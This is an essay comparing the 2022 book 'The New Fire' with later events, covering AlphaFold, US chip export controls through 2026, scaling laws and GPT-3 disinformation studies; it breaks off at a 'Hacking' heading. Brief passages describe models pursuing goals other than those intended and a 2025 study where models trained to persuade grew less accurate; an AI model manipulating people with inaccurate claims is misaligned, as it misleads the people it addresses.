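# "The New Fire" (2022) by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie: its expectations about AI and geopolitics, compared with later events

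## The book, its authors and the claims that can be tested

*The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI* is a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie about artificial intelligence and international politics, published by MIT Press on 8 March 2022. They argue that data, algorithms and computing power have put AI at the centre of competition between the United States and China, and that the technology need not favour autocracies over democracies.

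Both authors worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Buchanan directed its CyberAI Project and had written two books on state hacking. Imbrie was a senior fellow. He had written speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry and advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to CSET's profile *Andrew Imbrie*.

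Buchanan and Imbrie finished "The New Fire", published in 2022, before either of them entered government. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, so they were writing about chips and language models more than a year before October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Fire, the AI triad and the three camps

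People often compare AI with electricity. Buchanan and Imbrie call that comparison "far too rosy" in *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, their five-point summary of the book from 2022. According to a review for the IET, a British engineering institution, they object that engineers have had a couple of centuries to make electricity safe, cheap and reliable, and nobody has yet done the same for AI. They think fire is the better comparison because it can support a civilisation or burn it down, depending on who tends it and how.

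Buchanan and Imbrie also chose fire because of its speed. An unchecked wildfire burns more each second than it did the second before, and they expected AI to accelerate similarly because its inputs were all growing at once. This part of the analogy is worth testing because growing inputs could have stopped producing much more capable systems. The claim that AI might do great good or great harm is compatible with almost anything that could have happened since 2022.

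The ten chapters fall into three parts. "Ignition" covers data, algorithms and computing power, then the ways AI can fail: bias learned from records of human decisions, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and machines that pursue a goal slightly different from the intended one. One example is a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that learned to identify which hospital had taken the picture, because one hospital usually had sicker patients. "Fuel" has chapters on inventing, killing, hacking and lying, which cover science, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and disinformation. "Wildfire" closes the book with a chapter on fear and a chapter on hope. In a review for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, Voorhees identifies two questions that run through the book: whether autocracies can harness AI better than democracies, and whether China has an advantage over the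 West.

Buchanan calls data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. In a paper for CSET, he summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He contrasted this with expert systems, an older method in which people wrote their knowledge into the program, as chess grandmasters did for the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His example of machine learning was GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator. It learned from about 540 gigabytes of human writing, used around 175 billion learned parameters to predict the next word, and needed several days of computing on high-performance machines.

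In *The New Fire*, Buchanan and Imbrie also sort opinion about AI into three camps. Evangelists want humanity to develop it for science and for everyone's benefit. Warriors want it to serve national security as well as science. Cassandras, named after the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody believed, think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its proponents expect. In the chapter on algorithms, the authors trace the split between evangelists and warriors to the algorithmic advances of the 2010s, which changed what AI could do and therefore who cared about it.

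A reader points out in *The New Fire*, a post on the blog Reimagining the Future, that the camps overlap. A warrior can share all of an evangelist's hopes for medicine. The Cassandra position also combines two claims, that AI is dangerous and that it is less useful than advertised, and someone can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Voorhees describes Cassandras as predicting disaster, which leaves out the second claim.

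### Expectations, conditional claims and recommendations

Buchanan and Imbrie attach dates to few of their statements about the future, and many of the statements are not forecasts. Some are expectations about where things were already heading, for instance that militaries were bringing in an era of lethal autonomous weapons. Later events can support or contradict these expectations.

A conditional claim is about what would happen if people took some course of action. The authors write that if we deploy AI too quickly and without foresight, it will burn in ways we cannot control. They also think democracies can integrate AI into their armed forces in a way that strengthens democratic values and puts autocracies on the defensive. If nobody takes the course of action, we can learn little about the claim from later events.

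Buchanan and Imbrie's recommendations, such as their proposed changes to American education and immigration, are not predictions. If a government adopts one, that shows the authors (or people who agreed with them) were persuasive, not that they had foresight. This matters especially here because Buchanan later helped make American policy on AI chips, and it would be a mistake to count his own work in office as a prediction come true.

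Buchanan and Imbrie also report many views that are not their own forecasts. They write that "some strategists" propose letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and that "theorists" worry that deepfakes will undermine the notion of truth. They attribute other arguments to warriors or Cassandras.

That leaves five expectations with enough content to check:

- Larger data sets, better algorithms and more powerful chips would keep yielding rapidly increasing capabilities, which in the summary by Buchanan and Imbrie is what makes AI resemble a wildfire.
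- AI would be a capable writer of disinformation, a view for which Buchanan and Imbrie cite a 2021 test where machine-written propaganda changed readers' opinions.
- New AI techniques "could" push the automation of cyberattacks further, in the cautious wording of Buchanan and Imbrie.
- Autonomous weapons would spread, and autocracies would have fewer qualms than democracies about letting machines kill, an assumption that the US Army instructor John Ringquist (2024), in a review of *The New Fire*, finds in the book.
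- AI would not hand autocracies a victory over democracies, since with the right approach, as the publisher's description of the book by Buchanan and Imbrie has it, "technology need not favor tyranny".

These claims differ a lot in how easily they could be proved wrong. A claim that something "need not" happen is easy to satisfy, because one plausible route to a good outcome is enough. Buchanan and Imbrie were arguing against the view that autocrats free of ethical limits would crush dissent at home and race ahead in AI-enabled warfare abroad, so a more useful test is how well that view has held up.

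### A dated forecast: 130 million proteins

Buchanan and Imbrie wrote in their summary that by the end of 2022 DeepMind would have "determined and made public the structure of more than 130 million proteins", a claim with both a number and a deadline. DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and the claim refers to its AlphaFold system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists want these shapes because a protein's shape strongly affects what it does, and finding a single one in the laboratory could take years.

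DeepMind met the deadline five months early. On 28 July 2022 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced that the public database was growing from nearly one million predicted structures to over 200 million (*AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*, Hassabis 2022). By then, researchers had deposited about 190,000 structures determined by experiment. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues 2023) reports that the database covers over 214 million sequences.

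Buchanan and Imbrie deserve only modest credit for this forecast, since DeepMind had announced the plan a year earlier. Fortune (2021) reported in July that the company intended to cover all 130 million sequences in a standard genomics library and might need about two years. That estimate fits AlphaFold's initial pace of 350,000 predictions in roughly 48 hours, and would have meant finishing in the summer of 2023. The official announcement, EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*, was more ambitious, with a plan for over 100 million structures "over the coming months". Buchanan and Imbrie chose a date between the two. This was a sensible reading of a company's timetable, but it is little evidence that they could see further ahead than the companies could.

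The word "determined" is also a problem. To determine a protein's structure experimentally, crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, use the scattered rays to compute a map of where the electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to that map. Other researchers use electron microscopes. AlphaFold infers a new protein's shape without such experiments, from the protein's sequence and patterns in related sequences, and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

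*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with electron density maps for 102 proteins with good X-ray data. The average correlation was 0.56, against 0.86 for the models that experimenters had deposited. Across a larger set, the backbone of a typical prediction was 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) away from the experimental one. Some mismatch is normal because the same protein takes slightly different shapes in different crystals, but two crystal forms of the same protein typically differed by only 0.6 ångströms. Even among the amino acids with the highest confidence scores, about one in ten was off by more than 2 ångströms.

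These errors are small for many purposes, such as comparing distantly related proteins. They matter more in drug design, where the position of a few atoms can determine whether a molecule binds. The predictions also left out ligands, the molecules that attach to a protein. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment.

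Buchanan and Imbrie gave the correct number but used the wrong verb. Their remark in the same passage that by 2020 AlphaFold could solve the protein folding problem "entirely" is overstated for the same reason. The achievement is still significant, and it supports their broader point that AI could speed up basic science.

### Reviewers, and the authors' later careers

Voorhees, a cyber analyst who has worked mostly for federal agencies, thought the authors even-handed on both of their main questions and welcomed the book as a corrective to alarmist commentary. He objected that some of their recommendations on education and immigration repeated things the United States had already tried, and that others were "simply not practical politically". He also thought they underrated the obstacles facing Xi Jinping, and that these could easily stop China from becoming the innovator Xi orders it to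 be. If he is right, the authors overstated China's prospects, even though their last chapter is about hope for democracies. He added that much of what passes for AI in cyber defence is hype, but that defenders were doing more with AI than the book describes.

Ringquist's review appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal, in July 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, which the authors had not seen when they wrote the book. He judged the material on hacking, machine learning and deception perhaps the most useful in the book. He also noted the authors' repeated claim that technology "is not deterministic" and that human choices shape it. This view is reasonable, but it makes their expectations harder to test, because a bad outcome can always be attributed to bad choices. In *Nature*, Andrew Robinson called the book an "authoritative, coruscating analysis", but this quotation comes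 from the publisher's page, which is unlikely to include any reservations he had.

Imbrie went from CSET to the State Department, advised the US ambassador to the United Nations on cyber and emerging technology, and then returned to Georgetown as an associate professor. Buchanan stayed in the White House until 2025. He began in its science office and then served as a director on the National Security Council, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Ben Buchanan*. He later became Special Advisor for AI and coordinated the administration's actions on the technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins. The news site Semafor described him as "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeats the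 phrase.

In a late 2025 interview that ChinaTalk released on 11 January 2026 as *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that many hypotheses he held when he arrived at the White House in 2021 "have come true", especially about AI's importance to national security and the central role of computing power. He conceded that he couldn't have proved them at the time. While discussing an Anthropic paper on Chinese hacking, he disclosed that he advises Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and other cyber and AI companies. He said he had no part in the paper.

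He volunteered the disclosure, and it doesn't make him wrong. But he is assessing his own forecasts and defending a policy he helped write, and he has commercial ties to an industry whose relations with government he still writes about. He and Tantum Collins wrote an essay in late 2025, which Foreign Affairs summarised for its podcast. It warned that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits and called for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the US government. The companies he advises could have a stake in the terms of that bargain.

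His later interviews are therefore weak evidence that he was right, and only fair evidence of what he believed in 2021, since people tend to remember their past views as neater than they were. His writing from before the outcomes were known is a better source for his beliefs. It includes a 2020 article that urged Washington to worry less about data and more about computing power.

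## Computing power as leverage over China

Buchanan made his case for using chips as a tool of foreign policy in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, the 2020 Foreign Affairs article, which the magazine Majalla reprinted. He wrote that China did well in data and algorithms but lagged in advanced electronics, and that American policy discussions treated computing power (compute) as "a boring commodity". His argument has four steps:

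1. Progress in AI depends on compute. Data and algorithms achieve little without it. Few academic researchers, if any, could have afforded the compute behind GPT-3.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply. American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held over 90% of the market for chip-making equipment. China imported 84% of its chips, and non-Chinese companies made half of the rest, so Chinese companies supplied only about 8%.
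3. Restricting chips or equipment could therefore slow China's AI development and keep China reliant on existing producers.
4. Equipment is probably the better target. If Western chips disappeared from the Chinese market, the lack of competition could help China build its own chip industry. China was less likely to be able to develop the equipment by itself.

Buchanan added that the window for acting was probably closing. He hedged most of this, writing that policymakers "should consider" restrictions, which "could" slow China. The third step also involves some tension, because a country that can't buy foreign chips doesn't stay reliant on its former suppliers. Equipment controls avoid this problem, since a country that can't make good chips has to keep buying them. Nvidia later used similar reasoning to argue for selling chips to China.

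*The New Fire* repeats the claim that compute drives progress but treats it as one of three accelerating inputs. In a 2020 article, Buchanan had singled out compute as the input that the United States could withhold, so the case for restriction is best credited to that article.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on exports of chip technology to China. They covered advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, and the equipment for making them, along with that equipment's components. They also limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories in producing certain chips.

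BIS extended these limits abroad with a foreign direct product rule, which requires a company outside the United States to get an American licence to sell a product made with American technology or software. Nearly all advanced chips are made with some American technology, so a Taiwanese factory couldn't sell China the chips that Nvidia no longer could. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as blocking China's access to high-end chips and to the means of making them.

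Under the 2022 export rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia was able to keep selling by lowering the speed of data exchange. BIS later concluded that these modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these modified chips, Nvidia's H800s.

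In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and adopted two other measures:

- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. An Nvidia H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800.
- Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres.

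A data-centre chip needed a licence if its total performance score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided a restricted processor into several smaller ones, each below the limit on total score, for the customer to connect. Dividing a processor lowers the total score of each piece but leaves its density the same. BIS set a lighter procedure for some weaker chips.

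BIS also added 13 Chinese chip developers to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need permission to receive American technology. Factories anywhere then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China later still, in December 2024. This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A fast AI processor is much less useful without it. At the same time, BIS introduced two more foreign direct product rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

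In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, the analyst Greg Allen says this took more than two years because the rules were complex and the negotiations involved many parties: several American agencies, the chip industry, and the governments of Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own equipment controls.

### Loosening and tightening in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the trained parameters of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, but later reversed that decision. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who persuaded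 Trump that China's dependence on American designs served American interests.

BIS made a larger concession in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a total score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of a product to China can't exceed half of the volume shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

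The Chinese government then became the obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible, even though the American government had licensed more buyers. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

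Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. About 600,000 H200 chips remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, in data centres that somebody else owned, even though BIS had required licences since November 2023 for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of May 2026 (described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

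A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets remote access to GPUs. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as a unit count as one.

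The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

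In early December 2026, American companies could apply to sell H200s to China but faced a presumption of denial for anything better, and the remote-access rule was in force. Congress was considering a group of stricter chip bills for the annual defence package, with the backing of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

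### Did restriction slow China?

The evidence that restriction slowed China is strongest for chip production. China hasn't been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories use to print the finest patterns on modern AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes Huawei's output as "a fraction" of what the American-led industry makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, but the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong was three times Kessler's figure.

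The success of the EUV control is slightly awkward to credit to Buchanan's advice, because the control predates it. The 2020 article reports that the Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of a $150 million machine. Buchanan recognised this as the control to build on.

The restrictions on older equipment have been much leakier. The American Enterprise Institute found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was acquiring and repurposing deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out to Buchanan that exports of chip-making equipment to China doubled after the controls began. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* argues that gaps in the equipment rules "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress.

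IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that the same rules have significantly set back Chinese production of AI chips. China can be well behind where it would have been with free access to equipment and still be well ahead of where a tighter ban would have left it.

Early commentary was much too confident about the effect of American sanctions on Huawei. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that draws on the Cold War's export controls, collects press descriptions of the company as "crippled" and "decimated." It also cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips in Chinese factories. The sanctions clearly hurt Huawei, but it is now the main customer for SMIC's advanced production.

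SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggling has brought more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. The conversion is rough and the chips presumably arrived over several years, but the total is large compared with Huawei's production.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from these hardware figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December 2026, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba claims its Qwen4-Max rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, Bloomberg reported in November in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in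 Artificial Analysis's ranking of all models that month. The best open-weight Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

That gap alone doesn't show how much the controls have held China back, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Nor does the success of Chinese developers show that compute is unimportant, since they have also had legal modified chips, rented chips and smuggled ones. A company can train one excellent model with a limited stock of chips and still be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people, and the American Enterprise Institute thinks this is where the shortage hurts Chinese companies most. A lead of some months is compatible with Buchanan's claim that restriction could slow China, but hard to reconcile with any hope that it would keep China out of frontier AI.

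### Self-sufficiency and buying time

The most common objection is that the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Reinsch et al. (2024) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that equipment controls push China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries, which eventually weakens American technological leadership. Events in 2026 give this some support. The Chinese government turned away H200s that its own companies wanted, partly to reduce dependence on American technology, and James describes domestic chips as cornering the market.

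CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China was pursuing self-sufficiency regardless of export controls. The equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before Biden's controls, and China's national chip fund bought a stake in its competitor AMEC in 2015. CSIS adds that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls.

The history in this reply is convincing, and Buchanan's article supports it. The chip fund dates from 2014 and aimed to meet 80% of Chinese demand by 2030. But the controls could still have made the existing policy more urgent. The comparison between sectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American government chose to control the hardest technologies, where China would have progressed more slowly anyway.

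Another complaint is that the controls came too late. Buchanan warned in 2020 that time was running out, but BIS took until October 2022 to restrict chips, another year to close the loophole Nvidia had found, and until December 2024 to restrict high-bandwidth memory. If the delay did harm, most of it came after people in government had accepted the argument.

Buchanan defended his position on ChinaTalk by arguing that a lead in compute "buys us time". He doesn't think the lead is worth anything by itself. If the United States fails to use the time, particularly to bring AI into national security work, "we get zero points". This conditional claim is harder to test than a claim that the lead is valuable in itself.

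### Buchanan's retrospective and the problem of credit

Buchanan regards his theory about compute as vindicated, but in the same interview he says he would have liked to do "even more, even faster". He would have used performance density in 2022 instead of 2023, restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and strengthened enforcement. He also describes a more aggressive option for equipment, which was to impose a near-total ban through a foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

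These are substantial admissions, though he presents them as adjustments to a sound policy. The density measure would have covered the chips that DeepSeek used. The equipment ban is closer to his own 2020 article, where he wrote that limiting equipment might be the most promising approach. The administration he served instead imposed its most sweeping restrictions on chips. That may not have been his choice, since he says he always favoured the maximalist position and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had to balance other concerns.

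Buchanan also discusses the argument that the American government couldn't enforce such rules because BIS is so underfunded. He calls this the best counterargument but rejects it, saying the government "should do this and could do this". The smuggling of about a million chips suggests that the objection deserved more weight. Perhaps the government could have enforced the rules with more money and staff, but predicting a policy's effects requires predicting how well it will actually be enforced.

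He was also too confident about the politics. He told Schneider that "the policy stuck" and that lobbying had failed to overcome a growing bipartisan consensus. Four days after ChinaTalk released the interview, and after months of lobbying by Huang, BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. The November rule and the bills in Congress have since made his view look better.

The adoption of the controls is weak evidence of Buchanan's foresight, because he was one of a small group in the White House who spent 2021 and 2022 working to introduce them. The 2020 article recommended restrictions but did not predict that they would be adopted.

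The effects of the export controls are a fairer test of the book's theory, because Buchanan couldn't control how Nvidia would redesign its chips, how much Chinese companies would smuggle or whether the Chinese government would refuse American products. But he helped set the technical limits, and later officials loosened and tightened them, so a poor result could reflect a bad theory, badly chosen limits or somebody else's decisions.

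His comparison between equipment and chips is the most informative part of his argument because it could easily have proved wrong, and so far it has held up fairly well. China has found several ways around the chip controls and is replacing American chips with its own, as he feared. But it still has no access to EUV machines, and its manufacturers depend on repurposing older foreign equipment that American and allied governments could have done more to restrict.

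## Large language models, disinformation and hacking

Buchanan's argument for restricting chips depends on compute continuing to produce better AI. When he and Imbrie wrote *The New Fire*, the best evidence for this was GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled in 2020. In the article that Majalla reprinted, Buchanan wrote that GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, correct grammar, unscramble anagrams and translate. He added that it could turn a headline and a one-sentence summary into a story that readers would struggle to recognize as machine-written.

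Buchanan and Imbrie expected growth in data, algorithms and chips to "yield rapidly increasing capabilities". They were right about the direction, and language models have since improved far beyond GPT-3. But they didn't quantify "rapidly" or say which abilities would come next.

### Scaling laws and eighteen doublings

Buchanan became convinced that compute was central between 2018 and 2020, "when the scaling laws crystallized", as he told ChinaTalk. He thought the strongest technical signal was a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, according to a simple formula:

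L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the error, C is the compute, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^−0.05, or about 0.97, so the error falls by just over 3%.

The pattern was regular enough that a company could estimate how well a bigger model would predict text before paying to train it, even if the return seems poor. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will gain as its error falls. Lohn and Musser point out in *AI and Compute* (2022) that GPT-3 learned to write passable code and rudimentary music, although its developers hadn't set out to teach it either.

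Buchanan's article cites OpenAI's estimate that the compute used to train top systems rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months. Algorithms improved much less. By 2018, matching the performance of a leading 2012 image-recognition system took one twenty-fifth as much compute as it originally had.

In January 2022, two months before the book came out, Lohn and Musser of CSET, Buchanan's research centre, warned that compute couldn't keep growing at this rate. GPT-3 had needed 3,640 petaFLOPS-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), already well below the 20,000 or so that the trend had predicted for the largest model at the time.

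They then extended the trend and priced it at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. The largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar could buy doubled every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027. Chip supply was another limit, because by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

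They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, because continuing it would require spending the whole of American GDP on a model. *Projecting compute trends*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2022 that training compute had been doubling every six months since deep learning began. This partly revises OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months, because it covers many of the same years. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

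Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected researchers to rely less on "brute-force" methods and more on efficiency and narrower applications. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for particular products. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A later projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, includes training runs a thousand times the size of GPT-4's, which CNAS said wouldn't require fundamental breakthroughs in chip design. Buchanan said in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years.

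The warning about the trend was correct, but the book's expectation still held, because a thousandfold increase in five years is extremely fast. Buchanan and Imbrie had predicted only that inputs would grow, which was a safer claim than a forecast based on the 3.4-month doubling time.

### Chatbots, private money and agents

Neither Buchanan and Imbrie's summary nor Voorhees's review mentions the mass use of chatbots, the scale of private investment in AI, or AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A short summary leaves out most of a book, so these omissions are weak evidence about what Buchanan and Imbrie foresaw. CSET's publications from the same period are a better guide to what people around them assumed.

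In 2021 GPT-3 was "not publicly available for use", and CSET's researchers needed OpenAI's permission to study it. They imagined a trained operator using it for a foreign government. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public the following year.

The assumptions about money were similar. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion to train, and wrote that this was "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". They apparently didn't see a company as the most likely buyer. According to Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion by late 2025, ten times its value when Buchanan's group in the White House was working on chips.

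Buchanan and Imbrie wrote that statecraft and AI would shape each other. But Buchanan has since described AI as probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector. Military funding for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and microprocessors gave the American government an understanding of those technologies and some power to direct them. He now says that, by default, it has neither with AI. The book's claim about statecraft may still hold, but private funding makes government influence harder to achieve than the book's phrase "how we tend it" suggests.

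### Disinformation: writing it and spreading it

Buchanan and Imbrie cite a 2021 test as evidence that AI is "adept at writing disinformation." Buchanan himself co-wrote the paper, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was best at producing many short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial. It could also give a news story a political slant and imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

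For the persuasion test, the researchers had GPT-3 write statements for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. Team members chose which statements to use, and survey respondents read them and gave their opinions. After respondents read five short messages against sanctions, the share opposed doubled. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill 2021) gives the sample as 1,171 Americans. At a security conference, the researchers spoke of "around 1700" participants (Infosecurity Magazine 2021), so the two figures may count different groups.

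Dunhill also reports that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, rising to 70% when they already agreed. When people already agree with a message, their finding it convincing is little evidence that it changed their minds. The doubling is more impressive, but we can't tell from a ratio how many people changed their minds, since an increase from 5% to 10% and one from 30% to 60% are both doublings.

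Buchanan and Imbrie's summary also overstates the result by saying that the AI wrote messages that "preyed upon racial, religious, and political differences" and successfully changed opinions. CSET describes these as two separate tasks. In one, a person working with GPT-3 wrote messages aimed at racial and religious groups, and the researchers judged them credible. In the other, the researchers measured changes of opinion, but the messages were about Afghanistan and sanctions and were tailored to people's politics. The summary appears to combine the nastiest messages with the best evidence of persuasion, and it doesn't mention that people selected the messages.

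Some press coverage went further than CSET. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected to headlines about GPT-3 duping humans. CSET had said that a flood of automated deception was plausible but not inevitable, and had treated its results as a low estimate of what such systems could do.

A later experiment found GPT-3's propaganda nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* describes a survey of 8,221 Americans about six claims from foreign propaganda, including one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. As a control, each person gave an opinion on four of the claims without reading anything. They then read an article supporting each of the other two, written by either a propagandist or GPT-3. About 24% agreed with a claim when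 they hadn't read an article, compared with 47% after reading the original propaganda and 44% after reading GPT-3's version.

Newer models can persuade through conversation, whereas GPT-3 wrote static messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructing them how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Both methods had larger effects than tailoring messages to the individual, which the book's summary emphasises. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

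Persuading a paid participant who reads to the end is much easier than reaching a stranger online. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI has some interest in reporting that people who misuse its models gain little from them, but the result fits what CSET expected.

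Buchanan and his co-authors had said from the start that text was only part of the problem. He told Axios for *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that GPT-3's real power was scale, because it let operators try many variants of a message. His colleague Lohn said at the conference that the harder part was acquiring enough social media accounts to spread the messages. CSET therefore recommended targeting fake accounts instead of trying to detect machine-written text. That advice has held up better than the book's brief summary of the study. The book was right that AI could write disinformation, but there is much less evidence that this ability has produced more successful campaigns.

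### Hacking

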